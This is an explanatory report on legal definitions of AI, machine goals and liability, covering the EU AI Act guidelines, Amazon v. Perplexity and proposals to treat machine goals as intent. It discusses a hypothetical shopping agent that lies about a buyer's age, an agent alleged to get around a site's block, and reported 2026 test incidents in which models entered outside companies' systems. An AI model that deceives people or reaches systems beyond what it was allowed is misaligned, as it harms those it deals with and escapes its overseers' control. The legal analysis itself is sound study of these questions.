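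The Commission's account of objectives does not clearly cover the shopping agent. A user's request for running shoes under a certain price states an objective clearly, but the Commission describes explicit objectives as encoded by the developer. The request might count as implicit because it arises from the agent's interaction with its environment, though this is an odd way to describe a written instruction. The Commission seems to have had in mind systems that do one job rather than ones that receive a new goal with every request.

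It also describes objectives as "internal to the system", which appears to mean that they concern the task itself and not the wider use a company makes of the system. In its example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Nothing in the example requires the assistant to contain a representation of accuracy, although "internal" sounds like the view that a goal is a state inside the machine.

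That wider use is the *intended purpose*, which for the assistant might be to help a particular department with certain tasks. Fulfilling it depends on the assistant's answers and on other factors, such as the documents the company supplies, the instructions for use, and how the assistant fits into the department's work. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) says that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. The EU therefore already has separate terms for the machine's goal and the provider's, and only the provider's requires a person's intention.

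The EU's definition can also cover face recognition, which definitions based on steady pursuit exclude. This is because the Commission doesn't require all seven elements of the definition to be present throughout a system's life, so some can be present only while developers are building it. Face recognition can meet the condition about objectives because its training reduces a measure of error, even if the finished network doesn't pursue anything.

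### Why "infers" matters more than "objectives"

Removing "objectives" from the definition would change hardly anything, whereas removing "infers" would extend it to a great deal of ordinary software, such as spreadsheets, which run by themselves and produce figures that influence people. The Commission names many kinds of software that it considers outside the definition, but it doesn't exclude any of them for lacking an objective. This is probably because an observer can deduce *some* objective from any machine's behaviour (the triviality objection), and the Commission gives no test for rejecting trivial ones.

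The Commission instead calls the capability to infer an "indispensable condition". Inferring here includes what happens while developers build the system, and the Commission recognises two kinds of technique that make it possible. Machine learning derives a model from data, while logic- and knowledge-based approaches draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have written down, as early medical diagnosis programs did. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute "rules defined solely by natural persons". The stamping machine and an ordinary thermostat fall outside the Act for this reason, not because they lack goals. A thermostat that learned a household's habits from data might well fall inside it.

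The Commission then describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition although some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

- *Optimisation aids* speed up or approximate established methods. One example is a model that approximates the physics of clouds so that weather forecasts take less time to compute. Another predicts traffic on a satellite network and allocates power and bandwidth accordingly.
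- *Basic data processing* follows fixed instructions, as when a database lists last month's customers or a program displays sales in a chart.
- *Classical heuristics* use rules of thumb to find good solutions quickly. The example is a chess program that uses minimax and a fixed method of scoring positions.
- *Simple prediction* relies on a basic statistical rule, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

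The satellite system is a surprising entry on this list because it learned from data and keeps adjusting its resources as demand changes. It therefore has a goal under the feedback definition, and probably under the others. The Commission excludes it because its adjustments improve computational performance but do not change its decision-making "in an intelligent way". This defines artificial intelligence in terms of intelligence, the kind of circularity Scherer admitted in his own definition.

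Excluding the chess program is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. Earlier, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that count as AI techniques, and minimax is a search method. The OECD, whose definition the EU borrowed, also treats such a program as reasoning. It gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules it needed to play legal moves, but it found good moves largely by reasoning about how the game might continue.

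The Commission's stated reason for excluding a minimax chess program is that it can assess positions without learning from data. This reason would not exclude Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to assess positions by playing against itself. Both programs have the goal of checkmate, and a user playing against them might notice no difference except in strength. The Act may still treat them differently, for reasons unrelated to their goal.

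Objectives have a small role elsewhere. The recital on inference describes machine learning as learning from data "how to achieve certain objectives". The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also disclose what they designed a model to optimise. This requirement is a sensible use of the origin definition, because developers have this information and can document it, though it wouldn't reveal goals they did not choose.

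### Criticism of the exclusions

In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (February 2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, made three main criticisms of an earlier version of the guidelines. The Commission kept the wording they criticised in the version it adopted that July.

Logistic regression is a long-established statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The Commission mentions it among the traditional methods in its passage on optimisation aids, so a reader could easily conclude that the Act never covers it. ICCL argues that the exclusion applies only to improving the efficiency of a calculation, and that the Act still covers a system that uses logistic regression to decide who receives public benefits. That reading is reasonable, but a public authority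 that wanted to avoid the Act's duties could argue the opposite.

ICCL also finds a contradiction between the guidelines and the Act. According to the recitals, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning *or* modelling, so any one of the three should be enough. The Commission accepts that the optimisation systems can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing.

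The Commission treats a system's many years of use as a sign that it is only basic data processing. It also excludes simple prediction systems because of their performance, while conceding that they may technically be machine learning. ICCL calls this reasoning strange, and about age that seems right, because how long a method has been in use doesn't affect how it works or what harm it can do. Performance is a better criterion, since a system that only calculates an average is easy to understand and check. But the Commission doesn't say how well a system has to perform before it counts as AI.

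Weitzel objects more generally that requiring inference, as about a third of the definitions he collected do, excludes very little. A chart that converts cups to litres derives new information from old using a simple model, and a sundial derives the hour from the angle of the sun. The sundial counts as AI unless inference requires a conscious experience of reasoning, in which case no machine is known to qualify. Scherer's dilemma about goals therefore also applies to inference, the condition that was supposed to narrow the definition.

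Weitzel also thinks it is incoherent to require a system to go beyond basic data processing. The mathematician Alan Turing showed that a very simple machine, which reads and changes symbols on a paper tape, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right rules. Every language model is therefore basic data processing, repeated many times. But this proves less than Weitzel suggests, because programs made of the same simple steps can still differ in ways that regulators can identify. One such difference is whether a program's behavior was learned from data, even though each step of the learning is simple arithmetic. Weitzel's own proposal relies on this difference, since he would replace inference with a requirement that the system use machine learning. His definition would leave out systems that run on hand-written rules, which he considers acceptable if the aim is to regulate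 the most powerful models.

*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) sets out to assess definitions of AI systematically, by whether they are technology-neutral, unambiguous and objective, include all AI techniques, and exclude other software and work from other fields. To check scope, it uses a set of examples of AI, of other computing, and of work that doesn't involve computing. None of the proposals it assessed from the US, the UK, the EU and Brazil was fit for regulation by this standard. In each jurisdiction, at least one definition was broad enough to cover work unconnected with AI, though later revisions reduced the problem in the EU and Brazil. The method requires agreement on which examples are AI, which is itself partly in dispute, but it at least makes drafters test a definition on cases before it becomes law.

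### When a broad definition does harm

According to Weitzel, the EU's definition covers Microsoft Word and the video game Minecraft. Word predicts how a sentence will continue and corrects phrases automatically. The Commission excludes systems based on rules written by people, which might exempt Minecraft but probably not Word's predictive text, because that relies on statistical models of language.

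Counting a word processor as AI has few consequences, absurd as it sounds. The Commission points out that the Act places no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. The main requirements apply to prohibited practices, a list of high-risk systems, and certain systems that must be transparent, such as those that talk to people. A company whose word processor is in none of these groups has little reason to care how it is classified. Covering too much is a minor defect in a statute if the definition only determines which systems the regulator looks at next.

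An overly broad definition of AI can do harm even in a law that singles out high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need certification, and Weitzel's list of these products includes furnaces. Suppose a furnace has a simple thermostat that shuts off the gas when the metal gets too hot. If the thermostat counted as AI, its maker might have to keep logs of its operation and arrange for people to oversee it, even though engineers have understood such devices for decades. The exclusion of systems that follow fixed rules is useful because it prevents this.

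An overly broad definition does much more damage when meeting it is the only condition for being regulated. Under Scherer's certification scheme, if "AI" meant any machine with a goal in the feedback sense, a thermostat manufacturer would have to pay for certification or compensate people for accidents that weren't its fault. A law that banned unlicensed AI systems would have the same problem. Scherer's objection to goal-based definitions is therefore a good reason not to use them in his scheme, but a weaker reason not to use them in a law whose duties depend on risk.

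### What a narrow definition misses

O'Shaughnessy considers covering too little a greater danger than covering too much, and recommends that regulators choose a broad scope by default. They should narrow it only if the law would otherwise be impossible to enforce, or if it addresses harms that only complex systems cause.

O'Shaughnessy's main example is from the UK, which cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Regulators used an algorithm to work out grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. It relied on statistical methods that were decades old, but it raised the same concerns about bias as modern AI. After protests from students and parents, senior civil servants resigned. He warns that harm from simple algorithms can easily go unnoticed because the mathematics makes them look objective.

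The Commission's exclusions might cover a similar algorithm in the EU. Grading exams is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but that list applies only to AI systems. An education authority could argue that its methods have been in use for many years and are therefore basic data processing. If the argument succeeded, the Act would protect students from a neural network but not from an algorithm that gave the same grades.

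Definitions that cover too much are also easier to notice and correct than those that cover too little. A company that has to comply with a law for no good reason will usually complain, and the legislature can then exempt it. Someone who loses a university place because of an algorithm the law doesn't cover may never learn that an algorithm was involved. This favours a broad definition, as long as duties depend on risk and regulators have the power to grant exemptions. But a definition can be so broad that regulators can't identify which systems to examine, as happened to the task force in New York City.

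### Narrowing a law by use, capability or size

A legislature can define AI broadly and limit the law in other ways. The EU's list of high-risk systems is based on use and includes systems for recruiting employees, admitting students, judging creditworthiness and dispatching emergency services. Regulators don't have to decide whether such a system has a goal, because the list refers to what people do with it.

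Weitzel notes that each entry in the EU's list of high-risk uses applies to systems *intended* for that use. Suppose a shopping agent learns, without its provider's knowledge, to estimate whether users can afford to pay in instalments, and stops offering this option to those it considers poor risks. Judging creditworthiness would then be an implicit objective of the agent but not part of its intended purpose, so the agent might not count as high-risk. The EU uses the broad term, "objectives", where it makes little difference, but relies on the narrower "intended purpose" to classify systems as high-risk, which matters much more. For some entries, the requirement of intent appears only in the list, so the Commission could remove it using its power to amend the list.

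Other laws set limits by capability. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the Commission can amend. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to "covered frontier models", meaning models above a certain level of skill in cyber operations. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the order expressly rules out treating the scheme as a licence requirement. Testers can measure a model's skill without settling what its goals are, but a model with modest skills can still do harm if it pursues the wrong goal on behalf of millions of users.

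A legislature can also limit a law by the size of the developer. New York did so in March 2026, when it amended its RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) reports that the amendments restrict "large frontier developer" to companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is only loosely related to danger. Two companies could sell the same shopping agent, and only the larger one would have to meet the requirements.

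O'Shaughnessy describes ways to avoid putting a precise definition of AI in a statute. The statute can define AI loosely and let agencies write exact definitions for their own fields, which they can update faster than a legislature can. Rules that make people liable for a specified harm may need no definition of AI at all. For example, a rule against misleading a seller about a buyer's age can apply whether the false answer came from a person, a shopping agent or a badly designed form. Such a rule avoids the question of which systems count as AI, but if it requires an intention to mislead, it still raises the question of what counts as an AI system's goal.

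### The change of name to "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, but the order gives it a much wider meaning. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the term uses the existing federal definition of AI, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", and the order leaves existing statutes and regulations unchanged.

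The new name could therefore mislead readers who take it in its ordinary sense. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence. A ban that used the order's definition would prohibit spam filters. If Weitzel is right about "human-defined", the ban would also not cover a superintelligence that had escaped human control and chosen its own objectives. Agencies use both terms for now, and California has told its own agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

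The legal definition may still change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, which Congress would have to enact. If Congress replaces the definition, it would lose little by removing "human-defined", since the phrase doesn't help exclude simple machines.

### Legal definitions of AI agents

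Forkast's *What is agent compliance* reports that as of 2026 no country has enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents, and Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) finds few American laws or court decisions that mention them by name. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that they describe agents inaccurately, in particular by attributing deliberation to systems that work by predicting text and by confusing what a model can do with how developers have built the system around it. The second confusion matters because the same language model can answer questions in a chat window or place orders in a shop, depending on the tools a developer connects to it.

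A California bill, SB 1106, takes account of those tools. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of *SB 1106*, the bill would define "agentic artificial intelligence" in the state's Civil Code, excluding systems that only respond to a user's direct prompts and have neither network access nor the ability to run commands on a computer. A chess program that runs offline would probably be exempt, while the shopping agent would not, because it needs network access to reach the shops. The exemption thus separates two machines that all four definitions of "goal" group together. An inspector can also check easily whether it applies, by finding out what a program has access to, without having to determine the program's goal.

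The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which gave electronic signatures legal force in the United States, already covers the shopping agent. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action, or respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing the action or response at the time. The definition doesn't mention goals, objectives, inference or intelligence. Read literally, it might include an electronic thermostat, but this does no harm because the Act concerns transactions, which thermostats don't make. Baker McKenzie thinks the definition is broad enough for modern AI agents. Under the Act, no one can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it.

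## Liability when a machine has a goal but no legal intent

Liability for a shopping agent's wrongs is harder to settle than the validity of the contracts it makes, because fraud, hacking and many other wrongs require somebody to have had a certain state of mind. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a bottle of whisky, and the agent enters one false age after another until the seller accepts the order. The user never mentioned an age, and the developer didn't want the agent to lie. Deceiving the seller was one of the agent's goals, at least under the feedback definition. But the agent isn't a legal person, so its goal doesn't count as anyone's intent, and a seller who proves the deception still can't name a person who intended it.

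A machine's lack of legal intent creates a gap in liability only where a rule requires intent. Victims of unintended accidents can still sue a careless driver or the manufacturer of faulty brakes. The gap matters most where a human who did the same thing would be liable, since a company could then escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

### Intent and black boxes

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) is an early statement of the problem. Courts infer intent from testimony, from emails that show what someone was planning, and from assumptions about how people usually behave. A neural network may act on patterns that humans can't perceive. Even its creators may be unable to explain or foresee its decisions, so what it does reveals little about what they intended.

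Bathaee sorts legal tests of intent into three kinds and argues that a black-box system can rarely satisfy any of them:

| Test | What a court asks | Example | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect intent | Did the person mean to cause this result? | Manipulating market prices | The operator may not know in advance what the system will do |
| Basis intent | What were the person's reasons? | A monopolist's business grounds for refusing to deal with a rival | Nobody can state the system's reasons |
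| Gatekeeping intent | Is there proof of intent, without which the claim can't go ahead? | Discrimination by a public authority | The claim may fail before a court considers the harm |

Bathaee gives the example of a program that learns from past decisions which students a university should admit. Suppose a public university's program learned to reject applicants from a certain group because admissions officers had once done so. The current officers could honestly say that they never meant to discriminate, but under the US Constitution, a rejected applicant would have to prove that they did.

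The difficulty of seeing inside the system is only part of the problem. Testers can learn a good deal about a black box's goals by interfering with it or by measuring how well a proposed goal predicts what it does. But proving that a trading program aimed to push up a price would not show that anyone at the bank had that aim, even if the program were fully transparent.

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale that depends on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. When a system only helps a person decide, that person's intent should matter most. When it acts alone, liability should be easier for claimants to establish, and courts should look at how well its creators or users restricted and monitored it. If the user of a shopping agent checks each form before it goes to the seller, the user is lying if a form gives a false age. If the agent works unattended, the developer's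 safeguards matter more.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that current AI programs don't have intentions the way humans do. They argue that if liability depended on intention, people who used the programs might be immune. They compare a program to an agent that has no intentions but creates risks for others. The program is never responsible, so the question is which people should answer for the risk.

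The law already has two ways to assign liability without establishing what anyone actually intended. It can ascribe an intention, as American tort law does when it treats people who know that a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. Or it can apply an objective standard, which compares someone's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Negligence is the usual example. Contract law also applies an objective standard, because it goes by the intention a party expresses rather than one it keeps private.

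Ayres and Balkin would use both. Courts would presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use a program would have to take reasonable care. Where the law already requires at least reasonable care of humans, the standard would stay the same, so nobody could lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human. A company that used software to manage clients' money would still owe them the highest standard of care, and an owner who was strictly liable for some harm would remain so.

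People could become liable in three ways:

- as *principals*, for what the program does on their behalf, much as an employer answers for an employee
- for lack of care in designing, training or supervising the program
- for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks for its users or other people

In the whisky case, the seller might argue that the user is responsible for the agent's statements, that the developer should have stopped the agent from inventing ages, or that a company offering the agent online should have tested it. The seller wouldn't have to show that any of them wanted to deceive.

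Bathaee objects to this approach. Negligence covers only harm that the defendant could have foreseen, and he thinks a claimant can't prove foreseeability when even a system's creators can't predict its decisions. He also rejects strict liability, because companies can't take precautions against effects they can't foresee and because the risk of huge claims would keep small companies out of the market.

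Both arguments seem too strong. According to a legal treatise that Bathaee quotes, a defendant must have been able to foresee the *kind* of harm. The developer of a shopping agent can predict that a language model will sometimes make things up, even without knowing which form will contain a false age. Strict liability would also leave the developer with choices, such as limiting what the agent may buy, taking out insurance, or not releasing the agent. Bathaee's concern about small companies is more persuasive, because insurers might charge a new company a great deal to cover a product with no track record.

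### Defamation without a state of mind

Under American defamation law, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a senator's crimes, and the model invents several. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. The developer has never seen the list, so the senator would apparently have no claim, however carelessly the developer had built the model.

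Under the proposal, the senator would have to show that the developer was negligent in designing or training the model. A reasonable developer would choose training material with care, filter out harmful answers, test the model, update it when new problems appeared, and warn users where it was particularly unreliable. A court would therefore consider how often the model invented crimes and how much a better filter would have cost, rather than what somebody knew about one sentence. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its role.

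Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, because journalists research a topic before they publish, while language models generate text on request. This distinction has weakened since 2024, as many chatbots now search the web before answering. Examining the design still makes sense, though, because the developer decides whether the model checks its sources.

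A person who prompts an AI model can have intentions, so Ayres and Balkin would apply ordinary defamation rules to anyone who publishes the model's output, with two changes. A user who designed a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, would be acting with malice. Other users would have to take reasonable steps to check what the model wrote, at least until models became reliable enough to trust.

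### What the requirement of intent protects

That duty to check raises a problem. If people were liable for every careless statement about a politician, many would keep quiet about things that were true, so the law makes such claims hard to prove. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning when it held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making online threats understood how threatening their messages were. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

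This is true of the program but not of its users. A blogger who repeated a false claim from a chatbot could be liable for failing to check it, while one who repeated the same claim from a careless friend would be liable only for malice. Developers might also make their models refuse all questions about politicians' crimes. Ayres and Balkin point out that the law doesn't protect malicious falsehoods merely because someone may want to hear them, but these refusals would block true answers too.

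Intent also distinguishes the worst wrongs from lesser ones. Copyright infringement requires no intent, but courts can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was "willful". Ayres and Balkin accept that a language model can't infringe willfully. They would instead allow AI companies the "fair use" defence only if they take reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as blocking answers that reproduce long passages of the training data.

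This approach can compensate victims, but it can't distinguish carelessness from fraud. A developer whose agent lied to a thousand sellers might be no more negligent than one whose agent sent a thousand parcels to the wrong address. Most people would still think the first case worse if they believed the agent was trying to deceive. The difference matters more in criminal law, because a fraud conviction condemns someone as dishonest, and it would be unfair to condemn a developer that way for merely testing too little.

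Liability can sometimes be based on what people learned after they deployed the agent. If sellers complain about false ages and the developer leaves the agent running unchanged, the developer knows the deception will continue, and ordinary rules about knowledge can apply. Evidence about a machine's goals can also be evidence of what a company knew. A test report showing that an agent persistently deceives sellers, for example, establishes what the company knew once it had read the report. A law that relied only on knowledge would give companies a reason not to run the test. A duty of reasonable care removes that reason, since a court could find that a reasonable developer would have run it.

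Legislators can also combine the two approaches. Ayres and Balkin mention a bill on AI in finance that two US senators introduced in December 2023. It would have made people liable for breaches of securities law without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breaches. This rule would cover the trading program that pushes up prices, although its operator might still object to being labelled a market manipulator.

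### Amazon v. Perplexity

When Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI shopping agent, the courts had to apply a law that requires intent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity released an update to get around a technical barrier within 24 hours of Amazon putting it up against Comet in August 2025. According to HaystackID, a company that helps lawyers manage electronic evidence, Amazon then contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent a formal demand to stop on October 31.

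Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's, presented itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser, and put customers' data at risk. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

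Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney called the case a close question but thought Amazon would probably win. Her injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected there. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

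At the hearing in June, one judge suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia.

The court's ruling of August 4, 2026 left that question unanswered. It overturned the injunction because Perplexity had probably not *accessed* Amazon's computers at all. The reasoning, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini and Rijo set it out, has four steps:

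1. To access a computer is to enter it or a part of it, as the Supreme Court held in an earlier case.
2. Perplexity's servers don't communicate with Amazon's. The browser on the user's computer loads the page, and the Assistant sends Perplexity screenshots and receives instructions on what to do next. Sending instructions is not entering.
3. The Assistant can't access Amazon's computers on Perplexity's behalf, because the Act applies to "whoever" gains access. The word covers individuals and companies but not software.
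4. The person who enters is therefore the user, with the Assistant's help.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that a ruling for Amazon might make ordinary users criminals for sending an agent to their own accounts. Amazon's claim under a California law failed for the same reason, because that law defines access more broadly but still applies to the *person* who gains or causes access.

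The ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" on the evidence available at an early stage of the case. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and it noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

On August 18, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit, according to the legal writer Kit Yona. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association supported the request, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and left it unclear when operators are responsible for their agents' actions. On September 10, the court left its ruling in place.

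The case then returned to the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the ruling depends on how the computers communicate. Amazon also blocked a shopping agent from Meta that month, citing conditions of use that its customers had accepted. It now relies more on contract law, where it doesn't need to prove hacking.

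### A ruling that did not depend on goals

Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at the checkout, and Amazon compared it to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between the comparisons, because the question of who entered has the same answer under both.

The Assistant's goal made no difference to this answer. If the Assistant had had a different goal, such as secretly favoring products that earned Perplexity a commission, the user's browser would still have been the only thing to enter Amazon's computers. But if the same software, with the same goal, had run on Perplexity's own servers and contacted Amazon directly, the court might have treated Perplexity as the one who entered. Wilson Sonsini accordingly advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use, which a company can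 do without making its agent any safer.

Goals could become relevant again if an agent did something its user never asked for. Perplexity argued that any intent to enter password-protected pages belonged to the user, who had given the instructions. This is plausible when a user asks the Assistant to buy shoes, since that involves opening the checkout page. But suppose the Assistant also opened a family member's account and used a gift card it found there. Under the court's reasoning, the user might have accessed the account but didn't intend to, Perplexity didn't access it, and the Assistant isn't a person. According to HaystackID, the court acknowledged that more autonomous designs might present different facts.

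The ruling also shifts some risk to users. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's customers. He also expects courts to examine how much a provider helps its users, and says a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" could become the legally relevant actor. Users who had to defend themselves might lack evidence because, as HaystackID points out, they may have only part of the record of what an agent did, with the rest on the provider's servers. The seller in the whisky case would need the same record to find out whether the agent was trying to deceive.

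### Models that entered other companies' systems

The hacking law is harder to apply to incidents disclosed in July 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside companies' systems during testing. No customer had requested a purchase or supplied a login that could explain the access. Whoever ran the test is the obvious candidate for liability, and a company that ran a model on its own equipment couldn't easily argue that someone else had entered the systems.

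But the law also requires *intentional* access. People who start a test intend to find out what a model will do. They probably didn't intend the model to enter the outside company's system unless they told it to, or knew it was doing so and let it continue. The model may have had a goal that required getting in, and under the feedback definition it did if it worked its way around obstacles. But under the Ninth Circuit's reading, the Act applies only to persons, so the model's goal can't replace the missing human intent.

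A court could avoid this result by presuming that a company intends whatever its model does. That would be a drastic step under a criminal statute, because a mistake in a safety test could then make the testers guilty of hacking. The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, also weighs against this presumption.

Negligence asks different questions, none of which requires a view on what the model or its testers wanted:

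- Could a reasonable company have foreseen that a model might leave the limits of the test?
- Did it restrict what the model could reach, in proportion to what the model was capable of?
- Was anyone watching, and could they stop the model quickly?
- Did the failure cause the outside company a loss?

The answer to the first question is probably often yes. A company that tests whether a model can break into computers has already considered that it might, and after July 2026 any developer would find it hard to call such an incident unforeseeable. Bathaee's objection to strict liability is also weaker here than for products on sale, because testers choose where and when to run a model and can postpone the test until it is secure.

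Negligence law would probably give no claim to an outside company that noticed the intrusion early and lost nothing, although the company would have good reason to object. It also does little to inform regulators, who may care more about what a model was trying to do than about the cost of the damage. For them, the model's goal is important evidence about whether the incident could happen again.

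### "Agent" as a technical label

The word "agent" can make these cases seem easier than they are. In law, an agent has agreed to act under a principal's control and owes the principal duties in return, which isn't true of a program that carries out tasks. *Agentic AI Part II*, an article from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that courts won't treat AI agents as independent legal actors, because AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court. The Ninth Circuit called the Assistant an AI agent but held that it was a tool.

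A statute can call software an "agent" without making it a legal person. Under a Connecticut law that Ayres and Balkin cite, electronic agents can form a contract, but the parties to it are the people or companies that used them. Ayres and Balkin say only that AI programs are *like* agents, and they use the comparison to identify the humans who are responsible.

If legal consequences followed from the label, companies could choose their liability by how they described their products. Amazon's complaint, for example, alleges that a Perplexity representative denied that Comet was "agentic", although the company's marketing said it was. What a program can do, who controls it and whose computer it runs on are better grounds for a decision, because a court can establish these facts whatever the company calls its product.

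Taking the label literally could also help developers avoid liability. An employer is generally not liable when an employee abandons the job to pursue purposes of his own. A developer might likewise argue that a shopping agent that lied about a user's age had exceeded its authority, so nobody was responsible for the lie. A victim can still sue the employee in the first case, but would have no one to sue in the second if the developer's argument succeeded. Ayres and Balkin would therefore ask whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent the agent from acquiring or pursuing a goal that led it to lie.

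## Proposals to count machine goals as legal intent

Ayres and Balkin assume that AI programs have no intentions, and they look for rules that don't require them. Other writers think the law can treat some machine actions as intentional. Courts can't observe intentions, so they infer them from what people say and do. They also attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds of their own. By the same reasoning, a machine's goal-directedness might count as intent, even if the machine is neither conscious nor a legal person.

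Four proposals from 2026 build on this idea but differ on what counts as a goal, what a court or regulator may conclude from one, and who should be liable.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay argue that the law has always used intent for more than describing someone's mental state. In Lucy v. Zehmer, a 1954 Virginia case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. Contract law therefore uses intent to decide which agreements are binding, whatever the parties privately thought. Criminal law uses it to help rank wrongs by how blameworthy they are, and tort law uses it to justify wider liability, fewer defences and punitive damages.

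On this view, a court should ask whether treating a machine's behaviour as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular rule. The behaviour has to be structured, intelligible and predictably directed towards outcomes, which combines the definitions of a goal by persistence and by prediction. Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh five factors:

- *autonomy*: how far the system chose its own means without human control
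- *persistence*: whether it kept to its objective and adapted to obstacles
- *reliance*: whether its design led people to trust it
- *opacity*: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did
- *context*: whether it worked in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people

Of the five factors, only autonomy and persistence concern the system's goals. A court might therefore treat a children's chatbot as acting intentionally on weaker evidence of a goal than it would require for a shopping agent. Gervais and Nay accept that the same system could meet the threshold in tort law but not in criminal law, and they see this flexibility as an advantage. But developers can't easily predict how a court will combine the factors, because they have no fixed weights.

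Developers, the companies that deploy the system, and users would remain liable, sharing responsibility according to what each controlled. In the whisky case, the seller could present the repeated false ages as an intent to deceive, and the court would attribute that intent to whoever the agent was acting for. The seller wouldn't have to show that anyone had been careless, which Ayres and Balkin's approach would require.

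Gervais and Nay don't extend this to criminal guilt, because nobody can punish a machine in a morally meaningful way. They would instead prosecute people who recklessly release a system despite knowing of a serious risk. A company that deliberately avoids testing its system could count as knowing what the tests would have shown. A rule based on knowledge gives companies an incentive to stay ignorant, and this would reduce it.

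### Two experiments on persistence

Gervais and Nay report two experiments meant to show that AI agents behave in ways that would lead courts to infer intent if a person did the same. In one, an agent had to build a web service with a login system while the computer kept producing faults, such as missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different objective and rarely just repeated a command that had failed.

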